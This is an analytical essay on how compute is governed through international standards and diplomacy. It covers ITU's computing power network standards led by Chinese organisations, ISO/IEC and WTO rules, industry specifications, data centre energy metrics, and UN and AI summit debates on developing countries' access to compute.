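Most technical standards on computing power describe how to connect it, share it and charge for it, whereas export limits and training thresholds measure it in order to restrict it. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Chinese organisations have led work on standards for the computing power network, which pools computing resources in different places and sends each task to a suitable one.

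A hospital in Shanghai might send a batch of scans to a computing power network without choosing a data centre. The network would compare free capacity, delay and price, then perhaps send the urgent scans to a nearby centre and the rest to a cheaper one in Guizhou, some 1,500 kilometres away. If different companies own the two centres and the line between them, they need a standard so that they all describe their resources in the same way.

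### The path through ITU-T

ITU-T, the union's standards arm, does its technical work in study groups, where governments, companies and universities can submit drafts. Study Group 13 is responsible for computing power networks, and ITU has reserved the numbers Y.2500 to Y.2599 for standards on them.

The framework standard, Y.2501, came first, in September 2021. The central idea of ITU's *Computing power network* (2021) is that the network's control plane, the part that decides where traffic goes, also spreads information about each site's computing and storage. The network can then match resources to what users need. China Telecom announced at the time that it had led the work.

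The later standard on terms and definitions, Y.2500, illustrates the procedure. A member first sends the study group a written contribution that proposes a standard, sets out its scope and names supporting members that commit to working on it. If the meeting agrees, the study group opens a work item. ITU's *Computing power network* (2025) gives 16 August 2024 as the registration date for the Y.2500 work item and lists four supporters, all Chinese: the state-owned operators China Telecom and China Unicom, the server maker Inspur, and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT). Inspur helped write the standard at ITU, a UN agency, even though the United States had put the company on its export blacklist in March 2023.

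Editors then merge the members' contributions into a single draft over several meetings. Y.2500 had five editors, and the study group kept three other ITU groups and the Broadband Forum, an industry consortium, informed of the work.

Once the draft is mature, the study group gives its "consent", which starts the final stage. ITU then publishes the text for a four-week "last call". If members send only small corrections, ITU approves the standard. If they raise substantive issues, the editors revise the text, and ITU either opens a further three-week review or returns the draft to a study group meeting. ITU last updated the Y.2500 entry on 28 July 2025 and approved the standard on 29 August, 32 days later. That is enough time for the last call but not for a further review, so probably no member objected seriously.

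ITU has two procedures for approving standards. The faster one is called the alternative approval process. The slower one is for texts with regulatory or policy implications, and it requires a formal consultation of governments and the agreement of at least 70% of those that reply. Study Group 13 used the faster procedure for both Y.2500 and Y.2501. A definition of computing power may well look purely technical when engineers approve it and become a policy question only when a regulator uses it.

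The faster procedure treats silence as agreement, so it favours members who turn up. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on cybersecurity, has complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. Taddei's friends in China, by contrast, "have planned it, they have organized themselves", according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*.

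| Standard | Content | Supporting members | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y.2501 | Framework and architecture | Led by China Telecom, by its own account | Approved September 2021 |
| Y.2500 | Terms and definitions | China Telecom, China Unicom, Inspur, BUPT | Approved August 2025 |
| Y.2501 revision | Framework, with new terms and AI services | China Telecom, China Unicom, CAICT, CICT | Under study; due December 2027 |

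### What early definitions can fix

Y.2500 defines "computing power", "computing power network" and the network's resources, resource nodes, providers and consumers. Later documents have to use these terms. The revision of Y.2501 began in March 2026, and ITU's *Computing power network* gives two reasons for it. The 2021 text had to match the new definitions, and the old architecture was based on general computing and "best effort" connections, which cannot guarantee the short delays that users of large AI models expect.

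The revision's supporters are again all Chinese. CAICT is a research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and CICT is a state-owned telecoms equipment maker. Three of the six editors also edited Y.2500. So far, the new definitions have mainly guided their own authors, which is weak evidence of influence over anyone else.

The definitions in these standards could matter more later. For example, a government might require every "resource node" to report its spare capacity. An operator would report a single figure if the term meant a whole data centre, but would have to reveal much more about its equipment if it meant each server. Anyone who joins the work in 2027 and dislikes the existing definition will have to argue for a change.

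A computing power network needs a unit for billing, because an hour on one chip can be worth many hours on another. None of the six terms is a unit, and neither FLOP nor the American export formula was meant for pricing. Chinese committees are working domestically on what the unit should be.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains the internet's main protocols, also works on this subject. In 2023 it set up a working group on what it calls computing-aware traffic steering. China Mobile engineers have been prominent there too, but the group uses different vocabulary from ITU and covers only the choice of where to send traffic. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argues that internet protocols belong in bodies like the IETF, which anyone can join for free and whose standards companies adopt only if they find them useful.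 An operator that shares this view can build a similar network without using Y.2501.

### China's national programme

China is also developing a large domestic counterpart to the ITU drafts. On 21 October 2025 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline for a national system of computing power standards, a few months after China had called for a unified system internationally. SESEC's *China Moves to Establish Comprehensive Computing Power Standards System* describes a plan to write or revise more than 50 standards by 2027. (SESEC is a European-funded office that follows Chinese standards for European industry.) The first of the draft's nine parts defines basic concepts, as Y.2500 does. Others cover data centre buildings, equipment, links between computing and networks, trading platforms, security and energy use. The draft also calls for international cooperation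 on standards to help Chinese technology and computing services reach foreign markets.

More specific work began in January 2026, when China opened 12 national standards projects for an integrated computing network. They are based on a 2023 policy on moving computing work from the crowded east of the country to the west, where land and power are cheaper. Several of the projects cover issues that the ITU series leaves unresolved, including how to measure computing power and its efficiency, how to meter it for billing, how to match buyers with sellers, and which interfaces to use for monitoring a data centre.

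Many of the same organisations work at both levels. SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* reports that more than 60 experts and industry representatives met in Beijing in April 2026 to review two of the drafts. Participants came from China Telecom, China Unicom and BUPT, three of the four supporters of Y.2500, as well as from China Mobile, whose research institute led one of the drafting teams. These organisations can settle their differences in Beijing and then bring a common text to ITU. Büthe and Mattli attributed roughly this advantage to coordinated national systems, although they had Europe in mind.

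SESEC warns that European firms will have to comply with the 12 standards to enter the market, but the law may not require this. All 12 project numbers contain the letter Z, which marks a guidance document in China's system, even less binding than a recommended standard. State-owned operators can still require compliance in their tenders, and a supplier that wants their business would then have little choice.

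Practice inside China has clearly changed. China Telecom, for example, runs a platform called Xirang that dispatches computing tasks across data centres with different owners. But the state wanted such networks anyway, and the operators were developing them while they wrote the standards. The standards probably make the networks easier to connect, but did little to bring them about.

### One country, one vote at ISO and IEC

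Only national members vote at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under their common rules, a committee opens a new project if two-thirds of the voting members approve and enough countries promise to send experts. A committee with up to 16 participating members needs this promise from four countries, and a larger one needs it from five. Y.2500's supporters would not represent enough countries, because China Telecom, China Unicom, Inspur and BUPT would together count as one.

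A draft then needs another two-thirds majority, and no more than a quarter of the votes cast may be negative. If 30 countries vote, with 22 in favour and eight against, the draft fails despite 73% support, because eight is more than a quarter of 30. A draft is therefore much easier to block than to pass. The Europeans also benefit because each of the 27 EU countries has its own member. Few committees include all of them, but eight that agree can stop a draft in a committee of 30, while China and the United States have one vote each.

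Countries also compete for committee secretariats. A secretariat organises meetings, circulates drafts and keeps the timetable. It is supposed to be neutral, but it learns of everything early and has some say over the pace. Kerry (2024) finds in the Brookings Institution report *Small Yards, Big Tents* that EU member states hold a majority of these positions across the two organisations. The American national member provides the secretariat for the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, even though the American system fits ISO badly in Büthe and Mattli's account. By March 2024 the subcommittee had issued 17 standards and reports and had another 27 in progress.

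Chinese authorities submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, and Chinese bodies tried to lead 285 international standards, many more than in 2024. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) cites these figures from China's State Council Information Office. They cover AI and much older industries, so they do not measure activity on compute.

### Whether volume brings influence

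The number of proposals is a poor measure of success because Chinese organisations have reasons to file them regardless of merit. Several local governments in China, for example, pay bonuses to organisations that lead an international standard. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether the numbers reflect skill or "volume-maximizing gamesmanship", but they think China may gain a first-mover advantage while the US government stays away.

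Kerry is less alarmed. People who have sat in committees with Chinese delegates told Kerry that the delegates were often constructive, and that attempts to game the system mostly failed because the process weeded out weak proposals. These insiders have some attachment to the system, but the best-known cases support their account. In 2006 the national members of ISO and IEC voted down WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, in favour of one from the US-based IEEE. In 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked ITU to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for the internet's basic protocol. European governments and internet engineers objected, and ITU never took it up, although its secretary-general at the time, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese.

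Those proposals failed because they threatened something others already used. Chinese drafts have done better where nobody else had much at stake. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies had made every submission to ITU on surveillance technology standards in the previous three years. It added that poorer countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Computing power networks look much more like the surveillance case than New IP. Western cloud companies already schedule work across their own data centres with their own software, so they have little reason to help with Y.2501 or oppose it.

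The authorship and adoption of the Y.2500 series are therefore well documented, but a change in conduct outside China is not. Such a change would most likely come through sales of Chinese equipment. Wong and Fedasiuk count more than $22 billion that Chinese firms have invested or contracted in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, and mention plans for joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. A ministry whose data centre came from Huawei may adopt the matching standards because they are convenient. In that case, the number of proposals in Geneva would be a poor guide to where the standards will spread.

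### How trade law gives a voluntary standard weight

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government takes some risk if it ignores a voluntary international standard. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base product regulations on international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate objective and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining country has to rebut that presumption.

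For example, a country could require every server on its market to report spare capacity in a certain format. The United States would find it harder to object if the format came from an ITU standard, while China could object if the country ignored that standard and invented its own format. An ITU standard written by Chinese companies would thus protect governments that buy Chinese equipment against American objections, even if no American company had accepted it.

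Two WTO disputes show what counts as an international standard. In the first, the European Communities let only one species be sold as "sardines", although an international food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002 and held that a standard can count as international even if the body behind it did not adopt it by consensus. But Peru had to show that the standard would serve Europe's purposes. In 2012, in a case about American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat the rules of a regional agreement as an international standard because countries could join only by invitation. ITU, which has 194 member states, easily passes that test of openness, but a consortium of companies might not. The United States, whose industry prefers private standards bodies, has long argued that openness and consensus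 should determine whether a standard is international, whichever organisation develops it.

The agreement still has limited reach over compute. It covers goods such as chips and servers, but renting computing power is a service, which falls under a different agreement with much looser language on standards. It also excludes the specifications governments write for their own purchases, and governments are likely to be the main buyers of national computing networks. Members may depart from a standard for national security reasons. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. No WTO panel has yet ruled on a computing power standard.

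### The specifications that companies write

Companies largely decide which hardware and software work together inside an AI data centre. Programmers usually write for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that the company launched in 2007 and controls alone. CUDA became a standard without a vote because researchers built nearly two decades of code on it, and moving that code to another company's chip means testing and partly rewriting it. Common tools such as PyTorch have made switching easier by hiding some of the differences between chips. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would open the source code of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in the hope that outside programmers would improve it.

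The links between chips are more contested. Nvidia's NVLink lets dozens of its chips work almost as one. Rivals and large customers, including AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft, formed a consortium to write an open alternative, UALink. The first version, published in April 2025, can connect up to 1,024 chips. China's Alibaba Cloud has had a seat on the consortium's board since January 2025, while Huawei published the specification of its own link, UnifiedBus, in September 2025. Companies do not appear to be dividing into two national blocs, since one Chinese company helps steer a mostly American consortium and another promotes a competing link.

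Server designs follow a similar pattern. Facebook founded the Open Compute Project in 2011 to share server and rack designs, and Nvidia contributed parts of its 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack in October 2024. In 2023, the project also published 8-, 6- and 4-bit number formats, backed by Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others. These formats can affect how American export rules treat a chip. The rules' formula uses a chip's best result at any bit length, so a chip that is unusually fast at one of the new formats gets a higher score.

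These specifications almost certainly matter more than the Y.2500 series for today's AI compute, because the five American companies that own most of it build around Nvidia's products, their own chips and consortium designs. However, the two kinds of standard overlap less than this comparison suggests. UALink connects chips within a data centre, while Y.2501 covers finding capacity across data centres with many owners. If governments in developing countries pool scarce chips in public networks, they will need something like Y.2501. The American companies have less reason to supply it because each prefers to keep customers on its own cloud.

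Governments can also damage their own companies' position in private standards bodies. After Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, some American engineers kept quiet in standards meetings or stayed away because they feared that technical discussions with Huawei's staff would count as illegal exports. The blacklisting was meant to weaken Huawei, but it arguably strengthened the company in those meetings until the Commerce Department allowed such discussions in June 2020. The department broadened the permission in 2022.

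### Energy standards for data centres

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) has gone all the way from an industry idea to binding law:

PUE = energy used by the whole data centre ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power it draws divided by the power that reaches its computers, so a centre that draws 13 megawatts, of which 10 reach the computers, has a PUE of 1.3. The rest goes mainly to cooling and losses in the power supply. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, introduced the ratio in 2007, and ISO and IEC made it an international standard in 2016, which gave legislators a measure they could use. A mandatory Chinese standard has set a maximum of 1.5 since November 2022. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law sets a limit of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026 and gives them two years to reach it. The European Union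 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their PUE and other figures every year.

PUE's effect on how operators run data centres is hard to separate from the effect of electricity prices. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, an industry adviser, the average PUE fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2020, before any of these laws applied, and has barely changed since. A common measure probably helped managers compare sites and cut waste. There is less evidence that the legal limits have had much effect, though the German ones are too recent to judge.

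PUE also doesn't measure how much computing the equipment does. If the operator of the 13-megawatt centre installs better chips that do the same work with 6 megawatts instead of 10, the overhead might fall only from 3 megawatts to 2.4. The centre would then draw just 8.4 megawatts, but its PUE would rise from 1.3 to 1.4. Conversely, a Chinese data centre with inefficient domestic chips can have a very good PUE.

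A standard for the chips themselves would affect trade quite differently. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2025 that China's planning agency was advising companies to equip new data centres with chips that met strict energy-efficiency rules, and that Nvidia's H20 did not meet them. Officials had not enforced the rules closely, and Chinese companies kept buying the H20. But the rules gave Beijing an environmental reason to reject the main chip Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

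International efforts are less strict. On 16 November 2026, the ITU and the Turkish presidency of COP31, that year's UN climate conference, launched the Antalya AI Pledge (ITU, 2026). Governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups can sign it. Signatories promise action in four areas: cleaner power and more efficient data centres, responsible design and purchasing, reporting on the environmental impact of AI, and support for climate-related AI in developing countries. They may add their own commitments, including on computing capacity. The announcement included no common limit on energy use or emissions.

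The pledge relies on ITU standards for its methods, including February 2026 guidelines for measuring an AI system's full environmental footprint. The organisers will track progress at each climate conference until 2030. A shared method could make companies' figures comparable, which they mostly aren't now. It might also produce better public data on where large amounts of compute are, since power consumption is one of the easiest signs of large-scale computing to observe. Both benefits depend on the biggest operators signing the pledge and reporting in detail.

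### What governments decided in Doha

ITU's study groups work within priorities that governments set every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference. The companies that draft standards in the study groups attend the conference as observers without a vote. Most proposals come from individual governments or from regional organisations whose members have agreed on a common text. The latest conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026.

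Its AI debate concerned Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, which the previous conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The resolution, ITU's first on AI, told the organisation to continue its AI work "within its mandate and core competencies", as quoted in Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. The drafts came from the United States and Canada jointly, and from European governments.

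In 2026 the United States proposed rewriting the ITU resolution on artificial intelligence, which it had helped to start. In September President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the US government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and that he hoped the world would follow, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). The American proposal for Doha made that replacement throughout the resolution, removed references to shared concerns about AI, and would have barred ITU from work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Anthony Rutkowski describes the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion article that favours keeping the existing text.

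Rutkowski counts five other proposals on the resolution and calls them modest. They came from the African Telecommunications Union, the European regional organisation CEPT, the Arab states, Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. India joined China's proposal although the two often compete for the leadership of developing countries. All three countries belong to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), whose preparatory group for Doha had a Chinese chair and Indian and Vietnamese officials among its vice-chairs. Rutkowski's list includes no common Asia-Pacific proposal, and Australia filed its own, so holding the regional chair apparently did not get China a regional text on AI.

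Of the 179 governments that attended the conference, 158 signed the final agreement. On AI, they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support the development of international standards, and help developing countries build skills and capacity. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) gives ITU's list of the main decisions, which mentions "artificial intelligence" but not computing power, chips or access to them. The nearest item is a general promise to improve energy efficiency. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users, so public sources do not show whether the revised resolution refers to computing power.

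Judging from ITU's wording, the American attempt to rename AI seems to have failed. It is harder to judge whether the attempt to keep ITU away from governance and ethics worked. The published AI priorities are limited to security, interoperability and training, as Washington wanted, but this is also close to what the 2022 resolution already allowed. The Internet Society, which has no interest in renaming AI, had also asked governments to keep ITU's AI studies within its technical remit.

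A Plenipotentiary resolution directs ITU's own work and does not regulate data centres. Its effect depends partly on money, and ITU had already asked for extra funds for its AI activities when it submitted its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* to its governing council. The computing power network series depends less on ITU's resolutions and funding. Study Group 13 approved Y.2501 a year before ITU had any resolution on AI, and the Chinese companies that support the revision supply most of the labour.

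## The United Nations, AI summits and the demand for access to compute

At the United Nations and at AI summits, governments argue more about who gets to use computers than about how to connect them. Developing countries have most of the votes in these debates but very little compute. The Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the General Assembly's 193. If it stayed united, it could pass almost any resolution, but it could not make an American company sell chips or a rich government pay for them, so developing countries look for wording that suppliers and donors will also accept.

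### How the General Assembly makes a text

A resolution usually starts with one government, the sponsor, which writes a draft, discusses it with other governments in closed meetings and submits it with a list of co-sponsors. More governments can join the list until the Assembly acts. The sponsor decides which changes to accept. If it refuses too many, an unhappy government can propose an amendment in the Assembly or ask for a vote.

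For larger agreements, the Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a rich country and one from a developing country. They collect views, write a "zero draft" and revise it after each round of talks. When they think the text is ready, they may put it under a silence procedure, which means it is accepted unless a government objects by a deadline. Co-facilitators are supposed to be neutral, but they choose what goes into the zero draft.

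The UN General Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, which only means that no country asked for a vote. If one does, each country has one vote, and a simple majority is enough except on important questions such as the budget, which need two-thirds. Resolutions are recommendations to governments, but the Assembly can also use them to instruct UN staff, for example to write a report. On compute, these instructions have so far had more effect than the recommendations.

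### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft of 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors. China was not among them, but it joined before the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March. China then sponsored its own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, again without a vote and with American support. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that four rounds of consultations preceded it.

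| Subject | US-led resolution (78/265) | China-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Help developing countries "harness data and compute resources" | No mention; "expansion of access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills" |
| The AI divide | "Resolves to bridge" it | The same words, plus cooperation on capacity-building |
| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | "on mutually agreed terms" |
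| Money | "technical assistance and financing", no sum | "financing and technical assistance", no sum |
| Business environment | Recognises a need for collaboration to make it "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" | "Calls upon the international community" to provide one |
| Role of the UN | Contributes to "global consensus" on safe AI | "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" |

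The word "compute" appears only once in the American resolution, in a sub-paragraph about helping developing countries build expertise and regulatory capacity, and not at all in the Chinese one. The two countries' later positions would suggest the reverse. China may have preferred the broader word "infrastructure" because it also covers the networks and data centres that Chinese companies sell abroad, but the resolution contains no explanation for the choice.

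The phrase "non-discriminatory business environment" first appeared in the American resolution, although readers often take it as a Chinese protest against American export controls. China or another government may have asked for it during the closed talks on that text, so the published versions do not show who wrote it. China strengthened the line by addressing it to the whole international community, whereas in the American version it follows a reference to collaboration between companies, governments and researchers. China also added a concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. Neither passage mentions export controls, and the United States does not accept that its controls break international law.

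The line had no visible effect on American policy. Six months after the United States supported the Chinese resolution, the Biden administration issued the diffusion framework with its caps on chip exports. The words "on mutually agreed terms" are also safe for suppliers, because a company that does not want to transfer its technology can refuse the terms.

Neither resolution brought new money. The Chinese one asked the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face, but "within existing resources". China's follow-up diplomacy included a high-level meeting on capacity-building, hosted jointly with Zambia. Zambia had been an early sponsor of the American resolution and was then one of the two co-facilitators of a much larger UN text.

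### Compute in the Global Digital Compact

That text was the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia released its zero draft in April 2024 as the basis for negotiation, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. The draft (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) included a request for the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, which would, among other tasks, "support the development of compute capacity that can apply existing AI models" to local data. The target was $100 million at the fund's launch in 2025, all from voluntary contributions.

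$100 million would buy some 3,300 leading chips at about $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The fund could have helped universities and ministries adapt existing models, but it was far too small to train frontier models.

Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* reports that governments showed interest in the fund but asked what it would add and what it would cost. It also notes a preference for strengthening existing bodies over creating new ones. The summary does not identify the delegations that raised these doubts. Donor governments usually have such concerns, so it is a reasonable guess that donors were prominent among those delegations.

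In July 2024, the co-facilitators of the Global Digital Compact put a third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), under a silence procedure. According to Surasky's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), four drafts failed to win consensus before the co-facilitators sent a final proposal to the president of the General Assembly on 9 September. The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia proposed an amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

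By then the negotiators had removed both the fund and the $100 million. The final text still promises partnerships to increase access to resources that include compute. On funding, however, it only asks the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building", a request that the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* now tracks. The UN still had a reason to discuss a global fund, because those options had to take account of a recommendation for one that its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, had made that same month.

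### A fund that grows on paper

In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Assembly the report it had requested, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). The report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable power and connections, few experts and hardly any computing capacity, while those in tier 4 train large models themselves. The report calls for every country to have a "minimum irreducible" capacity of skills, compute, data and models, supported by a national strategy and international cooperation. For tiers 0 and 1, it recommends a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services.

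The report estimates that a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Spending the whole $3 billion on chips at $30,000 each would buy 100,000, a fifth of what the United Arab Emirates may import in a year under its agreement with Washington. The actual number would be much smaller, because the fund would also pay for training, data and advice.

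The report's ideas for raising the money are inventive but fairly weak. One is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would have to total between $2 trillion and $10 trillion to raise $1 billion. The report's model is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, so a similar scheme would need almost eight years to reach $1 billion. Passengers in participating countries also had to pay the charge, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time.

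Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and cancelling a country's debt if it invests the same amount in AI. Companies could also contribute compute credits, which pay for time on their cloud services, in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. Credits are probably the easiest contribution to obtain, since they cost the company less than their list price and may win it a long-term customer.

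The report warns that governments and other donors have announced AI funds "without a clear identification of funding sources". It lists a $60 billion fund for Africa among recent announcements and calculates that even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from these announcements.

| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Zero draft of the Compact proposes a fund | $100 million |
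| September 2024 | Final Compact asks for a report on options | None |
| July 2025 | Secretary-General's report proposes a fund | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| February 2026 | Guterres appeals for it in New Delhi | $3 billion |
| July 2026 | Guterres promises recommendations soon | None announced |

In New Delhi, Guterres said the fund would provide "affordable computing power", among other things, and described the appeal as "encouraged by the General Assembly", according to the United Nations transcript. UN News (2026) reports the argument that $3 billion is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the largest companies, but they are not required to contribute.

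In July 2026 Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that recommendations for the fund would come soon. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. Governments find it easier to nominate an existing centre than to give money to a common fund. No donor appears to have made a large public pledge to the fund by that July. The UN's tracker still marks the Compact's financing request as completed, because the Secretary-General has submitted the report.

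### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The Compact also led to two permanent bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The zero draft had asked the panel for a report every six months, early warnings and help with common definitions. Costa Rica and Spain then co-facilitated the talks on the details, which had produced a zero draft and two revisions by June 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The Assembly created both bodies that August, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. It asked the panel for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it.

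The United States opposed the panel, and its diplomats argued that it went beyond the UN's mandate. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The two could not block the appointments because no country has a veto in the Assembly. It is unclear whether losing the vote hurt the United States, since the panel cannot inspect a data centre or require a company to report its compute.

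El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United States sent working-level officials. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists Guterres's four priorities as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

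Access to compute was on the agenda, since the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists "bridging access and capacity divides" as one of the four themes, but it competed with many other concerns. Brookings found that, in some 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The panel's preliminary report gave the meeting a different emphasis by warning that safeguards were falling behind AI's abilities.

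Some submissions asked for compute directly. The Global Center on AI Governance, in its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, asked for a dedicated global fund for compute in developing countries, especially fragile states. CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation, proposed a global public facility, a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

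None of them got a commitment. The meeting produced a summary by the two co-chairs, which records the need to bridge AI divides and strengthen infrastructure. The summary is not binding, and because governments did not negotiate it, it is probably franker than an agreed text would have been.

### What a summit host controls

The AI summits are separate from the UN. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. New Delhi's was the first in a developing country, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The series has no charter or permanent secretariat, so the host chooses the theme, the invitations, the working groups and the timetable, and its officials write the first draft of the declaration. Britain focused the first summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. India chose "impact"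 as its theme, meaning mainly what AI could do for development.

India set up seven working groups and chaired them all alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The first meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources group, on 6 November 2025, was a 90-minute video call with 55 minutes for open discussion. Governments then had one week to send written comments. A ministry with a large AI staff could meet that deadline, but a small one would have found it easier to work from India's text.

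The invitation, the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting*, included a note on the issues. The note named "AI compute, datasets, foundation models, and skilled talent" as the resources to share, proposed "shared compute hubs", and suggested treating these resources as "shared global Public Goods". It also included a question on how countries could pool AI infrastructure. Its three guiding questions all concerned how to widen access and did not cover limits on compute.

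India was partly offering its own policy as a model. Its national AI programme had gathered more than 38,000 AI chips from private operators and was renting them to Indian researchers and start-ups at a subsidised 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour. The programme probably made "shared compute hubs" sound practical to the other governments on the call.

Three months later, the specific language was gone. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated among EU governments on 10 February, has the same passage on resources as the final declaration. The wording was therefore settled at least nine days before the summit, and the leaders only had to decide whether to sign it.

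The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) recognises "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" but never mentions compute. India's more ambitious ideas are in a separate document, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists among the official results. The declaration "take[s] note" of the charter as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". In UN usage, under a 2001 General Assembly decision, taking note of something implies neither approval nor disapproval.

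The declaration also says that the charter promotes access "while respecting national laws". Export controls are national laws, so the United States could endorse the passage without changing any licences. The published drafts do not show who asked for the weaker wording. The United States had an obvious interest in it, but so did any rich government that expected to be asked for money.

Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the text. They include rivals such as the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list, and Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are missing. Some absent governments may not have attended, but a summit's host decides who takes part, whereas every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly.

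### Paris as the contrast

France had hosted the previous summit, in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit's statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Some 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, and the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

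The Paris summit produced something more concrete than New Delhi's charter. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the statement in advance, highlighted a planned "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". The summit also launched a foundation, Current AI, with an announced $400 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, four times the amount requested in the UN's zero draft. The foundation has focused more on open data and software than on chips. Its example suggests that, at least at first, a few willing donors can do more than a long list of signatories.

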